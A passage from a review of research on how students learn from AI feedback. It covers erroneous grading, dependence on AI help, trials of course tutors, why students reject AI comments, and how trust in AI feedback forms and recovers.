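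Learners' opinions of the feedback don't resolve this, because the study's published abstract contains contradictory statements about how useful they found it. According to one sentence, learners rated feedback that was always wrong as more useful than the other two kinds, but according to a later one, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The first result would mean that learners valued comments they also judged inaccurate, but the abstract supports neither result.

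### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways at once that no single difference can explain their results with confidence.

| | Li, Hsu and colleagues | Li, Song and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Describing Python code | Statistics problems | Maths problems |
| Error | Wrong mark above correct model answers | False statement in a chatbot's response | Error in some or all written comments |
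| Comparison | Correct mark | Chatbot without planted errors | No feedback |
| Main outcome | Altered question in the same session | Accuracy during practice | Identical questions before and after |

The findings may conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Illinois study and the chatbot study compared wrong feedback with correct feedback, while Steinbach and colleagues' maths study found that wrong feedback was better than none. Both results can be true, because a comment with an error in it may still direct a learner to the right part of the problem or include several correct steps. The maths study does not show that errors are harmless, since students who gained more than the group without feedback may still have gained less than they would have from correct comments.

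*From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 165 physics students, who were told that an AI "peer" could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. Students who discussed physics misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher on a later test than those who discussed the history of physics. Students can evidently benefit from talking to an unreliable partner, but the trial cannot show how much the errors reduced their learning, because no group had a reliable one.

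The outcome measures may also have favoured the maths learners. After false positives in the Illinois study, 14% of the incorrect later answers would have been correct for the original question. The students may have memorised the model answer or assumed that the question had not changed. Steinbach and colleagues used identical questions, so such answers would have been marked correct, and memory could have contributed to the gains they measured. But memory of the questions alone would have helped the group without feedback equally, so it cannot explain why the group with wrong feedback did better.

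The best-supported explanation is the visibility of the errors. Recognising the mistake went with better later answers in the Illinois study, and undetected errors went with worse learning in the chatbot study. The maths learners at least sensed that their feedback was unreliable. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites older research on worked examples that also fits, in which students understood more after correcting wrong solutions than after studying only right ones. Students asked to correct a solution know that something in it is wrong. Nagashima and colleagues infer that the effect of an error depends on how learners engage with it. This is still conjecture for AI feedback, because none of these studies compared how much some students learned from a visible error with how much others learned from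 the same error when it was hidden.

In an experiment reported in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), 560 people judged the accuracy of text from a language model, some of it false. Those who saw web search results or ran searches themselves rated the false content as less accurate than people without search did. Because this was not a learning task, it shows only that outside evidence can expose an error. The statistics learners also had a search engine but still missed most of the errors, perhaps because they had exercises to finish and checking was optional.

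The error rate might also matter. The maths study is the only direct test of this, because it randomly assigned learners to different rates. Only the group given a mixture of right and wrong feedback failed to gain significantly more than learners without feedback. This could be because learners may notice when feedback is always wrong, but keep trusting all of it when some is right. However, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two groups differ, particularly with an average of only 63 learners in each. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also found that people who never learn the right answers do not always notice consistent errors.

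None of the planted error rates is close to the 7% that Herklotz and colleagues found in Munich. At that rate, a student might read a dozen sound comments before a bad one, and by then would have good reason to trust the next. Each error could therefore be harder to notice when errors are rare, even though rare errors do less damage in total. A current project at Saarland University, *Fallible AI tutoring*, varies both how accurate an AI tutor is and how confident it sounds, which could help separate the effects of error rate and tone.

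The nature of the task is the most speculative of the candidate explanations. Learners can often check a comment on a maths problem by putting the answer back into the equation. They have a harder time checking a statement about what a statistical term means, or a judgement that a description of code is clear enough. If this difference matters, errors in essay feedback should do more harm than errors in algebra feedback, but no study has planted comparable errors in both.

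### Knowing enough to notice

Prior knowledge helps learners notice errors because it gives them something to compare the feedback with. In the maths study, learners who scored higher on the first test were better at identifying wrong feedback, but their prior knowledge did not significantly change how much they gained. That study therefore leaves open whether prior knowledge protects learning. The chatbot study suggests that it protects at least their performance, since learners who knew less statistics lost more accuracy when they met errors.

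The Illinois survey appears to contradict this. Students who expected an A recognised false positives 18% of the time, compared with 28% for students who expected a B or C. Their modelled chance of a correct later answer also fell by more percentage points, from 45% after a correct mark to 19% after a false positive, while the other group's fell from 24% to 11%. The two falls were similar in proportion, but the weaker students started from a lower chance.

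Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers and so more likely to believe a mark that confirmed them. They did not test this explanation, but it would reconcile the findings. A false positive can occur only on a question that the student got wrong, so an A student who receives one lacks the knowledge needed for that question but still has the confidence of an A student. The first test in the maths study covered the lessons that learners were working on, so it was probably a better guide than their expected course grade to whether they could spot an error.

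Noticing an error is also of limited use to a student who cannot learn from the correction. When Illinois students judged their answers accurately, those with higher grades were more likely to get the later question right. One interviewee understood very little Python and answered every question in both sets wrong. The student could not tell whether the grader was correct and agreed with it by default. The model answers were little help even when the student accepted that an answer was wrong. The student said talking the code through with a tutor would be an easier way to learn.

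Li suggests that teachers might keep such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept, and introduce them once students know the basics and are preparing for a test. Stevens News presents this as a temporary precaution. The chatbot study measured learners' prior knowledge but did not vary it, so nobody has yet shown that teaching the basics first would reduce the harm.

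## How relying on correct help can weaken unaided work

Students can also learn too little from correct feedback. Suppose the student arguing for free buses writes "less cars would enter the centre", and a chatbot changes "less" to "fewer". A student who accepts the change without asking why may well write "less buses" in the next essay. If the chatbot had only queried the word, the student would have looked for the rule, which is that "fewer" goes with things one can count, and got the practice the assignment was meant to provide.

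A student who accepts a dozen such corrections may take the ease of the work as a sign of understanding it, and after many such assignments may come to depend on the help. To test for dependence, researchers take the AI away and compare people who have used it with people who have not.

### Unaided work after a short session with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited online. Two experiments used fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test. One group worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other had no AI. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could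 type "answer?" and copy the reply.

The AI disappeared without warning after 5 to 12 problems, and everyone then answered three more questions alone. Each session took about 15 minutes. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. The table shows how they did on the last three questions, with each gap given in standard deviations (SD).

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group, others | Gap | Skipped: AI group, others | Gap |
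|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57%, 74% | 0.45 SD | 20%, 11% | 0.27 SD |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71%, 77% | 0.20 SD | 10%, 7% | 0.10 SD, not significant |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 0.42 SD | 8%, 1% | 0.42 SD |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. After this and other checks, the group without AI had lost 43 people and the group with AI had lost 6, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with an unaided test at the start. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, then removed it before the last three questions so that both groups lost something. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6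 percentage points but remained significant.

Wrong answers on the last questions suggest that people couldn't work alone, while skipped questions suggest that they didn't want to. The evidence for unwillingness is weaker, because the largest and best-controlled experiment found no clear difference in skipping. People may also have skipped questions out of annoyance at losing a machine that did the work for them, especially since their answers had no consequences.

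In the fraction experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution on the same screen, including people in the group without AI. The experiments therefore compared people who tried a problem before seeing its solution with people who could get the solution first. They are evidence that seeing the solution before trying a problem does harm, but they give little reason to avoid corrections after an attempt.

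In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They got 65% of the last questions right and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76% right and skipped 5%, much like the group that never had AI. The few who reported not using the AI got 89% right. All these groups had similar scores on the starting test, but they chose how to use the AI. People who asked for hints may have been more willing to work, and a starting test of three easy fraction questions was unlikely to detect that.

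Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who never try alone do not find out what they are capable of. The experiments tested neither explanation, and because the unaided questions came right after the help, the effect might fade within hours. There is some evidence of longer-lasting harm. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on tests several weeks later.

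### An open chatbot and one that gives hints

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help in a high school mathematics experiment. Some students practised with an open chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them answers. Others used a version with safeguards that steered it towards hints. Students with the open chatbot did better during practice. After they lost access to it, they scored 17% lower on exams than students who had never used it, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles. The version with hints avoided at least part of this loss.

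Both groups had AI help, so the comparison suggests that getting answers on request caused the harm. This evidence is stronger than the survey answers in the fraction experiment because students here did not choose which version they got. Hints reduced the loss, but a student who practises with them and then does about as well as one who practised alone has gained nothing lasting from the AI.

Some of the loss may also have come from wrong answers, because GPT-4, now an old model, made mistakes in mathematics. Liu, Christian and colleagues largely avoided this problem by supplying the solutions, so their fraction experiments are better evidence that correct help can do harm.

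### The Maryland trial

Fifteen minutes of work on fractions is a poor guide to what happens over a whole course. The University of Maryland tested a course tutor throughout the autumn 2025 semester, before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 of its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Fifteen randomly chosen instructors added the tutor to their classes, and the other 15 taught without it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew its answers from materials the instructor had selected.

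Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had access to the tutor, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Homework scores did not rise, so the trial did not reproduce Bastani and colleagues' finding that students did better in practice but worse on exams.

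The grade effect is uncertain. Across all the courses in the trial, including those matched only with a similar course, it was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The trial also provides less evidence than the number of students suggests, because the researchers randomised instructors rather than individual students. If a few strict markers were assigned by chance to the group with the tutor, that alone could have lowered its grades.

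A more serious problem is that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such large effects are implausible with so little use. A rough calculation supports this. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, an average fall of 0.29 standard deviations would require their grades to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of about 6 standard deviations, which is hardly possible.

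Either access affected students who never opened the tutor, or the two groups of classes differed for some other reason. Instructors may have taught differently once they had a tutor to refer students to. Students may have taken the tutor as permission to use other chatbots, which were available to both groups anyway. Neither possibility has direct support. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put the wider release on hold.

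The trial provides almost no evidence about feedback on students' work. Only 0.7% of requests to the tutor were for feedback on something the student had done, while about 74% were for information, explanations or solutions and 11% were for practice or test preparation. The tutor also gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the semester. First-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, had an estimated loss in grades more than twice that of other students. This result most deserves a follow-up, though it is open to all the same doubts.

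### Feeling that one has learned

Students who depend on AI may not realise it, because using a chatbot can make them feel that they have learned a lot. A study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, published in *Interactive Learning Environments* in June 2026, measured both this feeling and students' test scores. According to Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, 88 university students worked on high school material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o while learning a new concept, solving problems or reviewing their answers.

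Students who used the AI to solve problems did better on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concept. But Illingworth (2026) points out in *You Did Not Learn That With AI* that, within the problem-solving group, the students who relied on the AI most scored lower on the test, yet reported more learning and more satisfaction. The researchers did not control how heavily each student relied on the AI, and weaker students may have needed it more. That could explain their lower scores, but it less obviously explains why they felt they had learned more than their classmates.

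*Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (rojasc) reports a similar gap between two sections of a course in a semester-long experiment. One section could use AI, while the other had to use study strategies without it. Students with AI reported more confidence and efficiency, but their supervised exam scores and final grades were no better and not measurably worse. They may therefore have been overconfident without becoming dependent on AI. Because each condition had only one section, the result could also reflect other differences between the two classes.

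When a task feels easy, students can misjudge how much they are learning. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study by Kreijkes and colleagues in which secondary school students who relied on AI-generated notes found comprehension tasks easier and put in less effort, but remembered less than students who had written their own notes. Even accurate AI notes could have this effect, because selecting and rephrasing material helps students remember it.

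Better homework marks can add to the false impression. In a study of 26,811 Chinese pupils, homework scores were 18% higher with AI and homework time fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but exam scores were a fifth lower (Rijo, 2026, *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*). The researchers suggest that AI gives pupils a deceptive sense of fluency (Zhang, 2026, *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*). However, they compared pupils who used AI with pupils who did not, and pupils who hand their homework to a chatbot may already be less interested in the subject.

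The same difficulty affects Choudhuri and colleagues' own survey of 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more and used it routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand and less critical thinking in their coursework. These are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, so AI use may weaken these habits, or students who care little about understanding may turn to AI more often. Students who were confident with computers, keen on technology and comfortable with risk were more prone to this pattern, and previous experience with AI did not make students less prone to it. Confidence in the subject itself may have the opposite effect, since students with more of it judged AI suggestions better in the Python experiment by Pitts and colleagues.

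Some students rely on AI even though they know it is bad for them. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes a study that Hamsa Bastani worked on, in which people training at chess could ask for AI help whenever they liked. The help reduced the effort they put into difficult positions, and they were still behind when the researchers tested them weeks after the training. In interviews, students said they had known that overusing the help would hurt their learning. One remarked, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." They asked for help anyway when a position was hard. Telling these students that an easy session teaches them little would not have helped, because they already knew it.

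### When AI help improved later work

Other randomised trials have found that people learn more with AI than without it, and that the gain can carry over to unaided writing. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) assigned people to practise writing with or without an AI tool, then tested their writing a day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more, even though they had put in less effort. They also improved more than people who had received personal feedback from experienced editors.

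These results seem to conflict with the idea that less effort always means less learning. Based on a further experiment, in which some writers only saw a cover letter written by AI, Lira and colleagues suggested that AI can teach by example. A good letter shows a writer how to open, what to include and what tone to take, and the writer can use all of this in their next letter. The answer to a fraction problem is just a number, which doesn't help with the next problem unless the learner also understands the method. If this is right, a rewritten paragraph might teach a student more than a corrected answer would, provided the student reads it closely.

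Other studies of writing, including the Michigan trial and the experiment by Fan and colleagues, found better essays but no clear gain in learning. Lira and colleagues tested people only a day after practice, and on the same skill they had practised. Their study is good evidence that a gain in writing can outlast the session, but it doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to a student's next essay, which may be weeks away and on a different subject.

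In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates read about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay in supervised sessions, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided knowledge tests, and the advantage was still there a week later, but the quality of their essays changed little. An earlier version of the paper attributes part of the knowledge gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. That is a good exchange for a student who has to learn the facts, but it would be a worse one on a writing course, where students are there to practise drafting.

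The incentive to learn may matter too. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to prepare for an economics test that rewarded good performance. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook material. They knew a test was coming, so they had a reason to make sure they understood the tutor's explanations. The participants in the fraction experiments were paid the same whatever they learned, and lost the AI without notice.

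Fischer and colleagues also tested whether students should work alone first. One group could use the tutor throughout, while another had to read a textbook for 10 minutes before getting access. The group with unlimited access did better by 0.21 standard deviations. This seems to contradict the fraction experiments and a smaller body of evidence for delaying help. The Hechinger Report describes a study in which students who first wrote an essay alone showed more brain activity when they later used ChatGPT to improve it. However, brain activity is not a measure of learning, and reading is different from attempting a problem. Students who have tried a calculation and got it wrong can compare their attempt with the correction, but they gain little from staying stuck on a definition.

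In several of the successful trials, the AI was also more tightly controlled than an ordinary chatbot. In the Harvard trial *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), physics students used an AI tutor that the researchers had designed around principles of good teaching. The students learned more than twice as much as in a class with active learning, according to Machine Herald, but The Hechinger Report notes that there were fewer than 200 of them, all at Harvard. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe two further trials in which AI improved results in live, chat-based maths tutoring. In one, a human tutor reviewed the replies of Google's LearnLM before students received them.

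Teachers can exert some of this control by choosing the exercises. Barshay describes Goblins, a maths practice website where teachers in Arizona assigned problems to 6,000 middle school pupils and an AI tutor helped with each step. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. They may have been more motivated, but half of the pupils practised that much, whereas only 15% of Maryland students opened their tutor even once. Pupils who get help with an assigned problem also still have work to do, whereas students using a chatbot that answers questions on request must decide for themselves whether to practise at all.

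These trials differ in subject, age group, length and choice of comparison, so they don't show which condition matters most. Some of the disagreement comes from what the comparison groups were given. In the economics trial, the comparison group had only a text to read, so the AI added explanations that those students didn't get. In the fraction experiments, the comparison group practised every problem and saw the solution after each mistake, so the AI had much less to add and could replace a good deal of practice. Students who would otherwise have no one to ask are closer to the situation in the economics trial, while those with well-designed exercises are closer to the one in the fraction experiments.

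## Why students reject AI feedback and lose confidence in it

A student who rejects an AI comment can't be misled by it or come to depend on it, but loses its help if it was right. Chen and Lou's translation students rejected almost a third of ChatGPT's suggestions. Many of those rejections may have been sensible, since some AI feedback is wrong or misses the point. Rejection is under-reliance only when the feedback was right, so it matters why students reject comments and whether those comments are bad.

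### The reasons students give

Boies (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments*, asked biology students at St. Mary's University in Texas why they had rejected AI comments. In autumn 2025, students in three of Boies's courses drafted either an infographic or an article for general readers. Boies, two classmates and ChatGPT-5 each reviewed every draft using the same rubric. Boies combined the feedback into one document without naming the sources, and students used it to revise their drafts. A week after releasing the final grades, Boies disclosed who had written what and surveyed the students.

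Of the 49 students who reported rejecting at least one AI suggestion, 55% said it conflicted with other feedback. Students could give several reasons, and 37% mentioned inaccuracy, 37% a lack of clarity, 29% a mismatch with the rubric, 18% a conflict with course materials and 16% a lack of time.

Boies hid the sources of the comments, so students could not have dismissed one for coming from a machine unless they guessed that it did. But they gave their reasons after learning which comments were ChatGPT's, which may have affected what they remembered. Conflicts were also easy to see because every student had several reviews of the same draft side by side, whereas someone working alone with a chatbot may have nothing to compare its comments with.

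When AI and human feedback conflict, the AI is not necessarily wrong. ChatGPT-5 and Boies sometimes disagreed sharply. A standard measure of their agreement on the content and accuracy of the bioinformatics infographics was zero, although there were only 15 drafts. Students didn't know which comments were Boies's, so they couldn't simply side with the person who would grade them. They had to pick the comment that seemed better, and the study did not check how well they chose.

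Students who work only with a chatbot give somewhat different reasons. In *Unpacking the rejection of L2 students toward ChatGPT-generated feedback*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied 45 computer science undergraduates who revised argumentative essays in English, a second language for nearly all of them. The students rejected 45.9% of ChatGPT's comments, and the researchers identified four causes. According to AlphaGalileo's *New Study Reveals Why Students Reject ChatGPT Feedback in Academic Writing*, the comments were unclear or did not match what students meant, required too much work, contradicted teachers or classmates, or felt impersonal and unsupportive.

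Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues (2026) apparently studied the same students in a companion paper, *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback*. The students, in Macao, wrote 250 words on whether AI might replace human workers, then asked GPT-3.5 for feedback in April 2023. They copied each comment into a table and wrote their response beside it. Of 357 comments, students accepted 62%, disputed 22% and ignored 16%. They disputed 26% of the comments on content, such as arguments and evidence, and 16% of those on grammar and vocabulary.

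Of the complaints that a comment was useless, 67% were that the AI had misread the student's intentions. One student, for example, rejected a criticism because the essay was meant to be neutral. Students also complained about vague comments. When ChatGPT told one student to write more clearly, the student objected that it had not said which sentence was unclear and "just told me to revise all the paragraph". Of the complaints about inconvenience, 63% were about getting too many suggestions at once.

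Some students left their essays unchanged even when they thought a comment was right. When ChatGPT suggested adding detail and examples, one student agreed but said the additions would put the essay over the word limit. A log of accepted suggestions would show this as a rejection, although the student did not distrust the advice.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 write more specific comments, but Boies's students still complained of unclear and inaccurate comments from ChatGPT-5. A better model may also misread an intention that the draft does not express, and its comment can then be useful. If a student meant to be neutral and the chatbot read the essay as a weak argument for one side, a human reader might do the same. A student who rejected the comment because the chatbot "misunderstood" would then leave the essay's intention unclear.

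### How errors affect the view of the whole system

Students also judge the system as a whole, and they can think it is much less accurate than it is. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of the Illinois grader that was about 90% accurate. In spring 2020, it marked homework and exams in a programming course of about 600 students. The researchers asked 70 volunteers, 49 in a survey and 21 in interviews, to estimate how often it made mistakes.

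| | Students' average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the grader marked wrong | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that the grader marked right | 17% | 15% |
| "Wrong" marks that were deserved | 55% | 94% |
| "Right" marks that were deserved | 85% | 76% |

On average, then, students thought 45% of the "wrong" marks were undeserved, when the true figure was 6%. A student who believes this has little reason to look for a mistake in their own answer. But a low opinion of the grader does not always lead students to reject its marks. In the later Illinois experiment, students also overestimated how often the grader marked correct answers wrong, but they usually agreed when it marked an incorrect answer wrong.

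Hsu and colleagues offer three explanations for the overestimate. Students may remember the times the grader wrongly marked them down better than the times it was right. They may also have heard about errors from other students, since those with a grievance were the most likely to post on the course forum. Finally, students who can't see what is wrong with their answer will count a deserved low mark as a grading error. Interviewees mentioned both their own experience and other students' complaints, but the study did not test how much each explanation contributed.

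Students who thought the grader marked correct answers wrong more often were more likely to call the grading unfair and to be dissatisfied with it on exams. On homework, where they had unlimited attempts, there was no clear link with dissatisfaction. The analysis was exploratory, and students who already disliked the grader may have given higher estimates of its errors for that reason. But the difference between homework and exams makes sense, because being wrongly marked down matters less when students can resubmit.

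Marking wrong answers right hurt the grader's reputation much less than marking right answers wrong. Of 22 interviewees, 19 had never considered that a wrong answer could be marked right. Errors that annoy students can therefore damage their trust more than errors that leave their misunderstandings in place.

Students also held the AI to a stricter standard than they held people. Nine interviewees wanted humans to do the marking, although teaching assistants made about as many mistakes as the AI.

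### Whether students reject the bad comments

Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, studied how American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) responded to errors by PyrEval, a system that checked their science essays. The essays had to explain the physics of a virtual roller coaster the students had designed. PyrEval searched each essay for six important ideas. It showed students a chart with a green tick beside each idea it found, an orange question mark beside each one it did not, and an estimate of its own accuracy. Students knew that PyrEval could be wrong.

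The researchers checked all 360 of PyrEval's judgements on 60 students' first drafts and found 91 errors. In 67 cases PyrEval ticked an idea that was missing, and in 24 it put a question mark beside an idea that was there. Students revised the idea in 22 of those 24 cases, but in only 15 of the 67 with a mistaken tick.

The low figure for mistaken ticks is unsurprising, because a tick gives students no reason to revise. The question marks are a better test of whether students reject bad criticism. PyrEval gave 105 question marks, and students acted on about 80 of them: 22 of the 24 that were mistaken (92%) and about 58 of the 81 that were correct (about 72%). If students had been telling good criticism from bad, they would have acted on a smaller share of the mistaken question marks than of the correct ones.

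Students did not act on 28% of the right criticisms, but this figure may overstate under-reliance, because some of them may have accepted the criticism and not known what to write. It is easier to reword an idea already in the essay than to add one the student has not understood. This could also explain why students responded so often to mistaken question marks. They may have believed the marks or made a small change to be safe, and in either case their revisions did not depend on whether the criticism was right.

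These students were young, and the chart gave them little to check. It marked each idea as found or not found, without showing which sentence the judgement was based on. Older students may do better with fuller comments on a subject they know.

The Macao students were studying computer science and had already discussed AI and jobs in another course. Ziqi and colleagues suggest that this background made them more critical of comments on content. If ChatGPT's advice on their arguments was poor, they were right to reject more of it. But they may also have been too attached to their arguments to accept sound criticism. Without an expert's assessment of each comment, we can't tell from the rejection rate which explanation is right.

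### The effect of knowing that feedback came from AI

Students may also reject a comment because they know or believe that an AI wrote it. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) asked trainee teachers to rate feedback and guess whether it came from a language model, an expert or a classmate. The model's feedback scored 7.52 for usefulness, slightly above the experts' 7.24. But feedback that trainees thought came from the model scored 5.87, while feedback they thought came from an expert scored 7.91.

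Trainees may have marked comments down because they seemed to come from AI, or they may have read a poor comment and concluded that only an AI could have written it. The researchers did not randomly assign what trainees believed about the source, so the ratings cannot separate these two explanations.

*Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having psychology undergraduates in London rate three short comments on a statistics answer, then rate them again after learning the sources. A teaching assistant had written one comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written another, and the third was the teaching assistant's comment as revised by Claude. The table gives average ratings from the 82 students in the analysis, on a scale from 1 to 5.

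| | AI | Teaching assistant | Assistant's comment revised by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: before, after | 4.12, 4.03 | 3.17, 3.25 | 4.03, 3.99 |
| Objectivity: before, after | 4.11, 4.01 | 3.31, 3.39 | 4.07, 4.08 |
| Genuineness: before, after | 4.11, 3.67 | 3.19, 3.32 | 3.82, 3.84 |
| Credibility of the source: after only | 3.28 | 4.18 | 4.04 |

The label made the AI comments seem less authentic and sincere, but had no significant effect on how useful or objective students found them. Ratings of the other two kinds of comment stayed about the same, so the fall is unlikely to come only from rating comments twice. The experiment may still understate the label's effect, because students who had just called a comment useful may not have wanted to contradict themselves a few minutes later.

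Credibility covered how trustworthy, reliable and ethical students thought each source was. They rated the teaching assistants well above the AI, even though they found the assistants' comments much less useful both before and after the disclosure. They rated the source of the revised comments almost as highly as the assistants alone, so some human involvement was enough to remove most of the credibility gap.

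The preference for AI comments probably depended on the quality of the human ones. Each human assistant had about 30 students' work to mark, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that lack of time made their comments worse. Claude also had the model answer and an instruction to give detailed feedback. A teacher with more time might have scored higher.

In an earlier Swiss experiment with a similar design, students did prefer human feedback (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024, *AI or Human?*). Telling students the source strengthened this preference and lowered their ratings of the AI feedback. Students who had failed to identify the source tended to rate the AI feedback higher, while those who had identified it preferred the human feedback. Recognising the feedback as AI-generated may have put students off, or closer readers may have noticed both its origin and its faults.

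In EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*, Nazaretsky said many of the Swiss students commented that AI did not know them as people and saw only what was in the system. They were partly complaining about sincerity, which fits the fall in genuineness ratings in London. They also had a reasonable point about accuracy, because a teacher who knows what a student has struggled with can give better advice. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reviews research on such labels and concludes that they do not consistently favour either humans or AI. The effect depends on which quality students are rating.

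Students may still use a comment they rate lower. In Boies's survey, students who had made infographics reported using AI feedback less than their classmates' feedback, and trusting it less. They had not known the sources while revising, so the label cannot have caused a real difference in use. Either the AI comments were less convincing, or students remembered their use differently after learning the sources. Among students who had written articles, reported use did not differ significantly between any two sources.

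Outside experiments, students trust teachers' feedback much more than AI feedback, even when they find both helpful. Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025), in *GenAI vs teachers who do students trust for feedback*, describe a survey of 6,960 students at several universities that Buckingham Shum ran with Michael Henderson and others. About half had used generative AI for feedback, and only these students compared it with their teachers' feedback. Glessmer (2025) reports in *How and why do students use GenAI feedback?* that more than four in five of them found each source helpful. About nine in ten considered teachers' feedback trustworthy, compared with about six in ten for AI feedback.

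Unlike the London experiment, the survey compared feedback that differed in content as well as in source. Students mentioned doubts about AI's reliability and said it lacked knowledge of their course, and few had used a system with access to their course materials. Their lower trust in AI feedback could therefore accurately reflect its quality.

Students also want more from feedback than trustworthiness. Those in the survey valued AI because they could ask it at any time and as often as they liked, and because asking a teacher felt riskier. They may reasonably keep using a source they only half trust, provided they check its feedback.

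### Whether off-target feedback damages self-confidence

There is little direct evidence on whether off-target AI feedback makes students less confident in themselves. The closest finding comes from Li, Song and colleagues' work with a statistics chatbot, in which errors that learners failed to notice reduced their confidence in their own ability. Those learners had to solve problems using false information. A student whose essay the AI has misread is in a different position, because they know what the essay was supposed to say.

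Such a student might dismiss the comment or conclude that the essay was badly written. Repeated criticism could be harder to dismiss. When ChatGPT repeatedly reminded one of the Macao students to use simpler language, the student explained, "my vocabulary is small and I can only express myself as much as possible." Ziqi and colleagues think the repetition may have discouraged students, but they did not measure self-confidence.

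Students who were already unsure of themselves may be most at risk. In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025), students rated their confidence in each answer before getting AI feedback. They reported studying the feedback most closely when the result surprised them. Students who had felt certain of a wrong answer reread the textbook and looked for other sources.

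This habit should protect a confident student from a false negative, since the textbook would show that the answer was right. An unsure student expects to be wrong, so the same false negative would not surprise them and they might not check it. It could then confirm their low opinion of their ability, when getting the answer right should have improved it. This is only a plausible inference from how students described their habits, because the study did not plant errors or follow students' confidence over time.

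How students work with AI comments also seems to affect their confidence. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) compared different workflows and found that students were more confident in assessing their own work when they dealt with AI comments in a more structured way. The study did not compare good comments with bad ones, or test whether the more confident students assessed their work more accurately.

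Whether a loss of confidence is harmful depends partly on whether the feedback is accurate. Sound criticism of a weak essay should make the student less sure of it. To show that inaccurate feedback does harm, researchers would have to give randomly chosen students comments based on a misreading of their work, and measure their confidence before and after. They would also have to record which students noticed the misreading, because those students may lose confidence in the AI rather than in themselves.

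### How trust recovers after an error

Hsu and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Dzindolet and others in which people quickly lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. Much less is known about how students regain trust in AI feedback, and the available evidence comes from studies of other questions.

Errors seem to do less damage when students can have them corrected. Students in the Illinois course could appeal against a mark. Six of the 22 interviewees said false negatives were frustrating but could be put right on appeal, and another seven were untroubled by them, some because of the appeals. But the students' average estimate of false negatives was still almost five times the true rate, so appeals may not have given them a more accurate idea of how common these errors were.

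As a stronger safeguard, course staff regraded every exam answer that the grader had marked wrong, whether or not the student appealed. They did not announce this, so students went on worrying about errors that staff would have corrected anyway.

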